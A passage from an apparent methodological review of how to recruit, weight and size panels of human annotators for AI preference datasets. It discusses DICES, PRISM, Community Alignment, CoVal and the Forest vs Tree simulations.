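Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to compare groups, so they aimed for equal numbers instead of census shares. For the 350 conversations, they planned to recruit 120 Americans, ten for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They recruited 123, each of whom judged every conversation, then removed 19 for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were members of Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Thirteen of the 104 were multiracial, a category the plan did not include.

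The quality filter removed six of the 29 Black annotators in DICES and none of the 22 Latino annotators. These numbers are too small to show that the filter was unfair, and some of the removed annotators had probably done careless work. But a quality filter changes who is in the sample, so developers should check whom it removes before relying on the quotas they met at recruitment.

PRISM also provides some evidence that recruitment matters. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from their participants, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that choice suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the US population as a whole than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the whole population, but their choices were worse for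 people who were not white, which the overall average concealed. No model suited everyone, and Americans chose even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside others. The panels chose among existing models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a panel's make-up would change a newly trained one.

Not all later datasets were more representative. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 still used only US crowdworkers. Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has more than twice as many annotators as PRISM, but they come from only five countries. Its main innovation is in the responses annotators chose between.

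### Correcting a lopsided sample

A developer that knows its annotators' backgrounds can correct some of the sample's imbalance afterwards by post-stratification, which means giving more weight to judgements from under-represented groups and less to the others.

Suppose younger and older people each make up half of the target population, and 70% of the younger but only 20% of the older prefer response A to response B. The developer recruits 100 annotators, but 80 of them are young. If each group's annotators are typical, 56 younger people and 4 older people choose A, so its raw share is 60%. To restore the balance, each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older person gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share is

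(56 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5) / 100 = 45%

The raw sample therefore gives the wrong winner. A reward model fitted to the raw share would score A 0.41 above B, while one fitted to the weighted share would score A 0.20 below B.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now relies heavily on 20 people. If two more of the older annotators had happened to choose A, the result would have been 50%. Survey statisticians approximate the loss with an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

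100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

After weighting, the 100 annotators provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error on a near-even split grows from about 10 percentage points to 12. Recruiting 50 people from each group would have avoided this loss. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using quotas and several recruitment channels from the start, with weighting as a later correction.

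More seriously, weighting assumes that the older people in the sample resemble those who are missing, but older people who do paid tasks online may differ from the rest. If 40% of them prefer A, compared with only 20% of all older people, the weighted share preferring A is 55%, and A again has the majority. Recruiting more people from the same source would not fix this. The groups must also cover everybody and not overlap, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. A developer therefore can't weight women and graduates as two groups, because many people are both.

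### When small groups run out of people

Age alone is rarely enough, because a group such as older rural women may differ from both older people and rural women in general, and a developer can only discover this by looking at the combination. But the number of combinations grows quickly. In DICES, three age groups and five ethnic groups (counting multiracial annotators) make 15 combinations, so the 104 annotators average about seven in each. If four of seven people prefer a response, the true share in their group could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

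Measuring a share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 people, so measuring it for each of 12 combinations takes 1,200 people judging the same item. Adding two genders and three levels of education raises the number of combinations to 72 and the number of people to 7,200. Researchers who recruit many people therefore tend to ask them about few items. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which 641 annotators judged the toxicity of only 15 examples.

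Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards the average of related groups. Suppose six of seven people in a group prefer A, compared with 50% of everyone else. If the developer counts that 50% as if it came from 20 people, the group's estimate becomes (6 + 10)/(7 + 20), or 59%, instead of 86%. The estimate moves less when the group has more members.

This keeps a developer from drawing too much from seven people's data, but it also makes a small group whose views really are unusual look more ordinary than it is. If that group matters to the dataset's purpose, the developer should recruit more of its members and then reduce their weight in the overall figure. Otherwise, the developer should report the number of people behind each estimate and combine groups that are too small to measure.

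### How well demographics stand for views

All this assumes that age, gender and ethnicity are related to people's judgements. Aroyo and colleagues use them as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly". There is good evidence for some connection. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale estimate that men in the PRISM survey were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a helpful, friendly or caring AI. They also estimate that people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely than less educated people to ask for truthfulness. Both results come from an exploratory search through many possible patterns, so they need confirming.

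These differences explain little of the variation between individuals. About 23% of PRISM's participants asked for that kind of warmth. If half of the participants were men, a gap of 12.5 points would account for only about 2% of the variation in who asked for it. Even in the weighting example, where young and old differ by 50 points, age accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and the rest is disagreement within age groups.

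Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps a model predict each annotator's judgements. They used 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 American annotators. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's judgements. They added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to these groups at random.

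Using the real groups made no significant difference to accuracy. On a 0-to-100 accuracy measure, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with layers for the real groups and 62.4 with layers for random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, respectively.

Orlikowski and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize from this result. Their model had about 20 judgements from each person, so a group label could help only by adding to that direct evidence. An earlier study by Gordon and colleagues on the same data found a benefit from group information, but it compared its model with one that predicted a single merged label. The two findings are compatible because someone's age may help predict a new user's preferences but add almost nothing once the model has that user's own judgements. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, with a small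 language model and a broad notion of toxicity. They expect group membership to help more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

The criticism is strong against a chatbot that assumes a woman wants a warmer answer, but much weaker against post-stratification, which needs only accurate group averages. In the weighting example, age predicts any one person's choice poorly, yet correcting for it changes the winner.

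PRISM also asked participants about their values, which seems more direct than inferring them from demographics. But how important participants said a quality was correlated only weakly with how much it mattered when they chose between models in conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may be responsible. A developer has reason to collect both demographics and stated values, and to check in a pilot which is related to the judgements it wants before using either to set quotas.

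### Simulated annotators

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so a developer that can't find enough members of a group might have a language model answer in their place, with a prompt such as "You are a 70-year-old farmer in Kenya". The model will usually produce a plausible opinion, but the developer needs to know how many real Kenyan farmers, if any, hold it.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a plausible persona is not the same as a person sampled from a population, and that generating many personas doesn't show how common each one is. Mentioning a group in a prompt can also make a model exaggerate how much that group differs from others. Suppose the developer in the weighting example had used personas instead of recruiting older people. If 40% of the personas preferred A, when only 20% of older people do, the weighted share preferring A would be 55% instead of 45%, and adding a thousand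 more personas would make this wrong estimate look more certain.

Developers can catch such errors by comparing the personas with real members of the group, but those are the people they lack. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, shows how few responses a dataset may contain from any one group. It draws on a larger companion set to the 350 DICES conversations, with 990 conversations judged by annotators in India and the US. Each question has 72 human responses on average, enough to check a simulation of the whole pool. Dividing them by country, gender and three age groups leaves an average of about six per combination, too few to tell a good persona from a stereotype.

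Personas can still help a developer try out a questionnaire or find views they had not thought of, as long as real people then confirm that someone holds those views. The personas' answers should not count as judgements from a missing group. Until the developer can recruit members of that group, the dataset's documentation should state that the group is missing.

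## Designing the answers and questions shown to annotators

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Even if a developer asks a representative sample of people to choose among four replies, if all four are secular, those who wanted a faith-based reply will pick the best of the four, and the dataset won't record what they wanted. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which researchers at Meta measured how narrow the usual range of answers is, then gave the annotators of their Community Alignment dataset a wider one.

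### Many values among people, few among models

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to match the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a question about who the Normans were or a request for a wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four answers. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model. For the other three, the researchers asked the same model for different perspectives and picked by hand two answers that took opposite sides on some value and one that balanced them.

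Most of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's position on each dimension was their average score. Positions varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them.

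The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human participants scored at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models on at least one dimension. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved to the opposite side in Hindi.

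The 41% excludes every occasion on which a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it doesn't measure the share of people whom the models please. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four answers. Americans chose the default most often, 61% of the time, and Indians least often, 35% of the time. Americans therefore usually preferred an ordinary model answer to the alternatives.

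The individual scores are also based on few choices. If the prompts were split evenly, each person saw about seven for each dimension, and an American who chose the default 61% of the time had only about three other choices to average. With three choices, someone who had no preference and picked at random among the other three answers would still score away from the midpoint 74% of the time. Some of the variation between people is therefore probably due to chance, and repeating some prompts would show how much.

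Neither problem affects the findings about the models' own answers. Averaged across models, a set of four answers drawn from one model in the usual way contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. The models are now old (one was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025), so the percentages may be different for current ones.

### Negatively correlated sampling

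Developers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Because the runs are independent, if 4% of a model's answers express traditional values, a set of four has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers per prompt, far more than an annotator can compare. Making the word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without changing the values it expresses.

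*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It needs only a change of instructions:

1. The developer sends the user's prompt once and asks for four responses that represent diverse values, without naming any values.
2. The model writes a first response.
3. It writes the second with the first already in its context, so it is less likely to repeat the same approach. The third and fourth follow in the same way.
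4. The developer splits the text and shows the annotator four separate answers.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. In one prompt, a user who was procrastinating wanted to chat. GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Of its four negatively correlated replies, two welcomed the chat as a rest and two steered the user back to the task. Only the second set requires an annotator to take a position on work and rest.

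The method still left many sets without a traditional or survival answer. It also relies on the model to produce diverse answers, so it will miss any perspective that the model does not associate with a topic.

To test whether the wider choice helps training, the researchers took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates for each: four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from Llama. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers then used these choices to steer two Llama models towards that value by four methods. The table shows the results for the larger model and traditional values. Each figure is how often the steered model's answers beat the original model's for traditional values, so 50% means no change.

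| Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen answers placed in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| The same, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Answers from 21 different models were little better than answers from one, because the models had the same leanings. DPO learns from differences between the winner and the loser, so it can't learn how much someone values religion from a choice between two secular answers. Results for the other values were mostly similar, with smaller gains for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. In the one clear failure, placing ten survival-minded answers in the smaller model's prompt moved it slightly away from survival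 values, even when the candidates were negatively correlated.

GPT-4o, rather than people, picked all the winning answers in this experiment, and it also scored the trained models. It matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Using the same judge for both tasks is a fair way to test whether a method can learn the judge's preferences from a set of candidates, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting model. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence, which covers two value dimensions, is much stronger for the claim that ordinary sampling fails than for the claim that their own method works in general.

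### What Community Alignment contains

Human annotators made the choices in Community Alignment itself, which has 233,319 comparisons from the survey's five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer from Llama. In later turns, they wrote the prompts themselves, and all four answers were negatively correlated. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of all comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

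Those shared prompts leave out the subjects people may disagree about most. The researchers had Llama generate them and told it to exclude politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but nobody else judged the same items. The dataset therefore records disagreement best on matters such as travel plans, career advice and wedding speeches.

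The quality checks were less likely than HelpSteer2's to exclude annotators with unusual preferences. In the attention tests, only one answer was relevant to the prompt, so annotators could pass regardless of their values. But the task excluded people in other ways. Annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English, even in Brazil and Italy, because the vendor's auditors needed to check them. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and often needed help by video call, which led to late or incomplete work. The researchers later selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it on education.

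### What each format records

Even with good candidate answers, designers still have to decide what to ask annotators about them. An annotator who wants a religious answer and sees one can pick it, rank it, rate it or explain what it gets right, and each kind of response records different information about their preference.

| Format | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two answers | Which one the person picks | How strongly, why, and whether they had a preference at all |
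| Choice with a tie option | The absence of a preference | Whether both answers were good or both were bad |
| Graded choice ("slightly" or "significantly" better) | Direction and rough strength | Whether either answer was acceptable |
| Ranking of several answers | Their order | The distances between them |
| Separate rating of each answer | How good each one seemed | Some comparability, as people use scales differently |
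| Written reason | What drove the choice | Ease of counting |
| Open request | Wishes that no answer met | Views the person did not think to mention |

Forced choice is quick and cheap, and it works well enough when one answer is clearly better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) examined where it does worse by having three annotators sort 150 pairs of answers and estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model trained on forced choices matched these estimates better on the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer (a correlation of 0.80) than on the other 106 (0.57). The model did about as well on near-paraphrases as on the other pairs, although forced choice might also be expected to mislead there.

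These results are only suggestive because there are so few pairs and the standard of comparison is three people's guesses. The question about ten people is still useful because it lets annotators report that opinion is divided, or that they expect to be in the minority, which a vote for A or B can't express. Padmakumar and colleagues found the guesses more reliable than a count of the annotators' own preferences. But the accuracy of a guess depends on the annotator's knowledge of other people. Three secular annotators, for example, may not realise how many people would want the religious reply.

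Strength of preference matters when a small majority cares little and the minority cares a lot. If six people slightly prefer A and four find it offensive, forced choice records the same 60–40 split as it would for a mild disagreement over wording. Graded choices distinguish the two cases, so the developer can decide whether strong feelings should count for more. Rankings do not, because an annotator who loves every answer may put them in the same order as one who can barely tolerate the best.

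A developer cannot tell from comparisons or ratings of answers whose interests the annotator had in mind. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that pairwise choices do not let people separate a personal preference from their view of the public good. Someone may enjoy flattery and still think that a chatbot used by millions should not flatter people. A developer can ask both "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which should the chatbot give to everyone?", though this takes more of the annotator's time.

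### CoVal and crowd-written criteria

OpenAI has tried to collect reasons in a form that can be counted. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each saw up to 20 prompts on contested matters, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. As in Community Alignment, the answers were varied on purpose. A model first listed different views of the ideal answer and then wrote answers to fit them.

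Participants ranked four answers and then rated each criterion in a ready-made list of six, called a rubric, from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. No other participant saw these added criteria, so each has only one rating, and nobody knows whether others would have agreed with it.

Language models filtered out unusable entries such as "+1", leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. OpenAI released them in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the remaining criteria, about 15 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept the compatible ones with the highest average ratings, up to four per prompt.

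Either version can be used to score a new answer. With the core version, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. With the full version, each criterion that the answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the total is divided by the highest achievable total. A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, can therefore count as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average, since both add 10 to the total (10 × 1 and 5 × 2). Averaging can also hide a conflict, because a criterion that half the participants rate at 10 and the other half at −10 adds nothing.

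To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 from the first study and 297 new, rank answers to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite of it guided by the rubric and another rewrite aimed at general helpfulness. When two answers had different scores and a person did not rank them equal, the person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for the core version.

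The two results are compatible because the crowd's average preference doesn't show how many people disagreed with it. If the crowd splits 70–30 on every pair and a score identifies the favourite three times in four, the score will match an individual's choice 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). With the same split, even a score that always identified the favourite would match only 70% of individual choices. CoVal did worse on the four answers in the original study, where the full version matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers were too different for a direct comparison.

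### What the core version leaves out

CoVal-core seems to lose nothing, at 76% against 75%, in a test that could hardly have detected a loss of minority views. The test compared the scores with an average ranking, in which a minority has little influence. All three answers were also versions of the one the crowd had already liked best, and none was written to please the minority.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version of the rubric for this prompt, participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that does not scold the user. The core version leaves out both. It keeps a warning about legal penalties, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a ban on encouraging job advertisements for men only. A developer reading only the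 core version would not learn that the participants' wishes conflicted over whether to reproach the manager.

For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes requests to give relevant Islamic context and to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version drops both. It keeps the criteria with the highest averages, so it favours those that most participants like and few dislike. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample.

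Whether criteria are compatible is also a matter of judgement. In one example, a parent asks for help in talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, without saying what those beliefs are. One core criterion is that the answer should avoid expressing personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold both views, but a participant who wanted strict neutrality might see a contradiction.

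A core rubric helps check whether an answer meets widely shared expectations. A critic can also remove a criterion and see whether the ranking of models changes, which is impossible with a vote alone. To study disagreement, developers need the full rubric and its individual ratings.

### Asking without offering any answers

Giving participants six ready-made criteria can steer them towards those six concerns. The PRISM participants whose wishes Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed had no list to choose from, and wrote about 40 words each on how an AI model should behave and what it should avoid.

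Besides the requests for truthfulness described earlier, 22% of participants asked for politeness and 21% for protection from harm, while 18% did not want the AI to push its own views or influence theirs. Restrictions on what the AI may discuss came up in 11% of responses. Of these participants, 65% wanted restrictions, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant had wanted to rehearse coming out, but the chatbot refused to play a transphobic parent. In a forced choice, this person would have picked the answer that agreed to play the part, and the dataset would have recorded a preference for compliance without the reason for it.

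Many requests came with conditions. One participant wanted the AI never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", and others accepted aggressive language only if the user requested it. A comparison of two answers tests only one situation, so it can't show whether a preference is a firm rule or a default that users may change. However, the survey encouraged some of these conditions by inviting people to describe how the AI should adapt to contexts such as professional help and storytelling.

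Open requests take much more work to analyse than votes. The researchers first had a language model build a list of categories as it read the responses, but the categories became too broad or redundant as the responses accumulated. One of the researchers then categorised all 1,500 responses by hand. Short, spontaneous responses also tend to reflect whatever is on people's minds, such as recent news about chatbots inventing facts.

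People can also choose something different from what they request. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. People who value truth can therefore still reward false answers when they don't recognise the errors, though two cases are too few to show how common this is. For factual questions, a developer could show annotators fact-check results before they choose.

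Open requests are especially useful before the main collection, when they can help determine what the candidate responses should contain. Before its large survey, Meta had about 200 people in each country judge ten sets of answers and write their own ideal replies to four more prompts. The results led the researchers to concentrate on the two value dimensions. Many PRISM participants wanted an AI to admit when it is unsure, so a developer could also show annotators an answer that admits ignorance beside a confident guess. Their choices would show how many still want the admission when it means going without an answer.

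## Deciding how many annotators judge each item

A developer who can pay for 1,000 judgements could have one person judge each of 1,000 items, or ten people judge each of 100. More items cover more kinds of prompt and response, while more annotators per item show more clearly how opinion divides on each one.

### What a small panel misses

If K annotators are chosen at random from the target population, the chance that none of them holds a view that 20% of people share is 0.8^K. If a share p of the population holds a view, the share of the panel that holds it typically differs from p by roughly the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/K). The table below gives these values for an item on which the population splits 60–40.

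The last column is for a developer who wants only an average over all the items, such as how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. It assumes that the true share averages 60% across items, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error for N items with K annotators each is then √((0.04 + 0.20/K)/N).

| Annotators per item | Items for 1,000 judgements | Chance of missing a view held by 20% | Chance that the majority picks the wrong side (ties settled by coin) | Standard error, one item | Standard error, average of all items |
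|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 49 points | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 333 | 51% | 35% | 28 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 33% | 32% | 22 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11% | 27% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 40 | 0.4% | 15% | 10 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | Almost none | 2% | 5 points | 6.5 points |

Going from three annotators to five costs two-thirds more per item and barely makes the majority vote more reliable when people split 60–40 on an item. A small panel is much more useful for correcting occasional mistakes than for settling close splits. If 90% of people would answer a question correctly, a majority of three is wrong only 3% of the time, so three annotators are often enough for a task with a correct answer.

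On a fixed budget, larger panels make the average over all items less precise, because the developer can pay for fewer items and extra judgements of one item provide no information about the items left out.

Starting with three annotators and adding more only where they disagree, much as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, can save money but misses some contested items. Three annotators will agree unanimously 28% of the time on an item that splits annotators 60–40, and those items would never get a fourth judgement.

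Small panels can also be wrong by more than these figures suggest. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) reproduces an item about a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators said it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 people who later judged the item said it didn't. If only 7% of people think it follows, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would say so about once in 300 such items. The original result could be due to chance, since the later project covered more than 3,000 items, or the two groups may have understood the question differently. Hiring more people from the original group would help only if the cause was chance.

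### The Google and Rochester study

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to split a budget for test data, the human judgements against which developers compare finished models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the split that most reliably shows which of two models is closer to human opinion. No real dataset has enough judgements to try every split, so they used a simulator:

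1. They fitted a statistical model to the answers in a real dataset. It could then generate any number of items, with any number of answers to each.
2. For each simulated item, they drew answers from a human panel and two machines. Machine A answered with the same probabilities as the humans, and machine B with distorted ones, so A was better by design.
3. They scored both machines against the panel.
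4. They repeated this many times, and then again with the two machines' answers shuffled together, which removes any real difference. The p-value is how often the shuffled answers produce a gap as large as the unshuffled ones. They counted a p-value of 0.05 or less as a reliable result.

In the five datasets, annotators rated the toxicity of social media comments, the safety of the DICES conversations, and the offensiveness of 4,554 items (D3code, with annotators from 21 countries), and answered two questions about job-related tweets. The total number of judgements allowed ranged from 100 to 50,000, and the number of annotators per item ranged from 1 to 500.

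The best panel size depended on the metric used to score the machines. Accuracy measures whether a machine's most common answer matches the panel's. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. If humans split 60–40 and a machine splits 90–10 in the same direction, the machine is counted as accurate, but its total variation is 0.30. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably identified the better machine, and the best panel size at that budget.

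| Dataset (number of possible answers) | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: annotators per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view (5) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes (12) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

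Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that developers often need more than ten. The table supports this when the goal is to measure the range of opinion. Korn and Welty recommend spending on more items instead if developers only want to match the majority.

The exception is the question with 12 possible answers, where a few people can't reliably show which answer is most popular. A preference comparison has only two or three possible answers, so it probably resembles the first three datasets in accuracy.

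Larger panels make accuracy less reliable for identifying the better machine, partly because they help the worse one. With more answers per item, the worse machine's most common answer is more likely to be right despite the distortion, so its accuracy catches up. In one example with 2,500 judgements, the better machine had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one annotator per item, but in only 65% with ten. By total variation, it scored better in 86% of runs with one annotator, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Ten annotators were worse than one or 250 on this measure, so developers shouldn't treat ten as a threshold above which a test becomes reliable.

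### How far to trust the numbers

With 120 annotators per item, 1,000 annotations cover eight comments, and with 240 per item, 250 annotations cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation where machine B has the same kind of fault throughout. A real chatbot may fail only on medical questions or only in Hindi, and a test of eight items would probably miss that. In the same simulations, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight annotators per item. Larger panels widened the intervals but also increased the measured gap between the machines, which is why the p-values could still fall.

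The results also depend on the method. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled the real DICES judgements instead of generating new ones from a fitted model. At the same distortion setting, the smallest budget for accuracy rose from 1,000 to 5,000, and the best panel grew from one annotator to 40. Cutting the distortion by a third, which made the machines harder to tell apart, raised the budget to 25,000. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) also reached 25,000 in simulations of numerical ratings, where detecting a difference in average error took at least 25 annotators per item even with 1,000 items.

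Nobody in the group has collected new data to check the recommendations. Pandita, Korn and colleagues say this was beyond their budget. There is also contrary evidence from human evaluations that rank competing systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents. This agrees with the last column of the first table if the ranking depends on average scores.

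The general advice is more reliable than the exact numbers. More items help to measure an average or match a majority, and more annotators per item help to measure how opinion divides on each one.

### How many judgements each person gives

*Forest vs Tree* assumes that each item has its own annotators, who judge no other items. In practice, annotators judge many items, and someone who is strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next. If the same five strict people judge a batch of 20 comments, their 100 judgements contain much less information about the public than 100 judgements from 100 people.

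Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect on the toxicity data, which came in batches of this kind. When the simulation kept each batch's annotators together, the budget needed to reliably identify the better machine by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The required budget at least doubled for all eight metrics they tried. On DICES, with the smaller distortion, accuracy no longer reliably identified the better machine at any budget up to 50,000.

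The mathematics is the same as for items. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. With m annotators who give n judgements each, the limit depends mainly on

(variation within each person / n + variation between people) / m

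Collecting more judgements from each person reduces only the error from variation within each person. With a fixed pool of annotators, some error remains however many judgements each person gives, and only recruiting more people can reduce it. For a fixed total number of judgements, this remaining error is lowest when every judgement comes from a different person.

However, a developer can learn almost nothing about an annotator from a single judgement. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response in seven comparisons out of ten. Someone with no preference for length would do so at least that often 17% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. They would pick the longer response in at least 21 comparisons out of 30, the same rate, only 2% of the time. A developer who wants to learn each annotator's tendencies therefore needs dozens of judgements from each, and more if the tendency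 is weaker or appears only on certain topics. Recruiting and training each new annotator also costs money, which is another reason to ask each one for more than one judgement.

More annotators can make a standard reward model worse. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes an experiment on simulated control tasks that increased the pool from 10 annotators to 100 without adding comparisons. Models that had to fit everyone with one set of criteria did worse as the pool grew, while a model that could assign different preferences to different internal components held steady. The scores measured success at the tasks, so they don't show which model represented the annotators better. But they suggest a developer should decide how to train on disagreement before paying to collect more of it.

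### From test data to training data

The chances of missing a minority or misreading a majority apply to training data too, because they depend only on sampling. The best panel sizes in the Google and Rochester study don't apply directly, because they are for telling two finished models apart. A reward model can learn a 60–40 split from single judgements of many similar items.

Research on training has often favoured single judgements. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and annotation is expensive, it is better to label many examples once than a few repeatedly, provided the annotators are good enough. Preference data meet the cost condition, because a model can write candidate responses for almost nothing. But the argument depends on each example having one true label, so it applies to only part of a preference dataset.

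A developer can also combine the two approaches by collecting one label for most items and many labels for a few. Zhang, Gong and Choi did this with models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced 5,000 single-label examples with 500 that had ten labels each, which kept the total number of labels the same. They trained first on the remaining single-label examples and then on the 500 with ten labels.

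On one collection of sentence pairs, the model's divergence from the distribution of human answers fell from 0.80 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% against the majority of 100 annotators, but fell from 67% to 65% against the original labels. The heavily labelled examples came from the same project as the 100 annotators' answers, so the model may have learned how those people interpreted the task as well as how much they disagreed. The result is encouraging for mixed designs, but the evidence would be stronger if the single labels had come from the same people.

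### Four ways to spend 1,000 judgements

In each of these designs, 50 annotators give 20 judgements each, so the only difference is how much their items overlap.

| Design | Items | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator judges different items | 1,000 | Average preferences over many topics | Which items divide people |
| Ten separate groups of five, with 20 items per group | 200 | A rough split on each item (standard error about 22 points) | Whether an unusual result comes from a group's items or its members |
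| Everyone judges the same items | 20 | A precise split on each item (about 7 points), and who tends to agree with whom | Opinions on any other topic |
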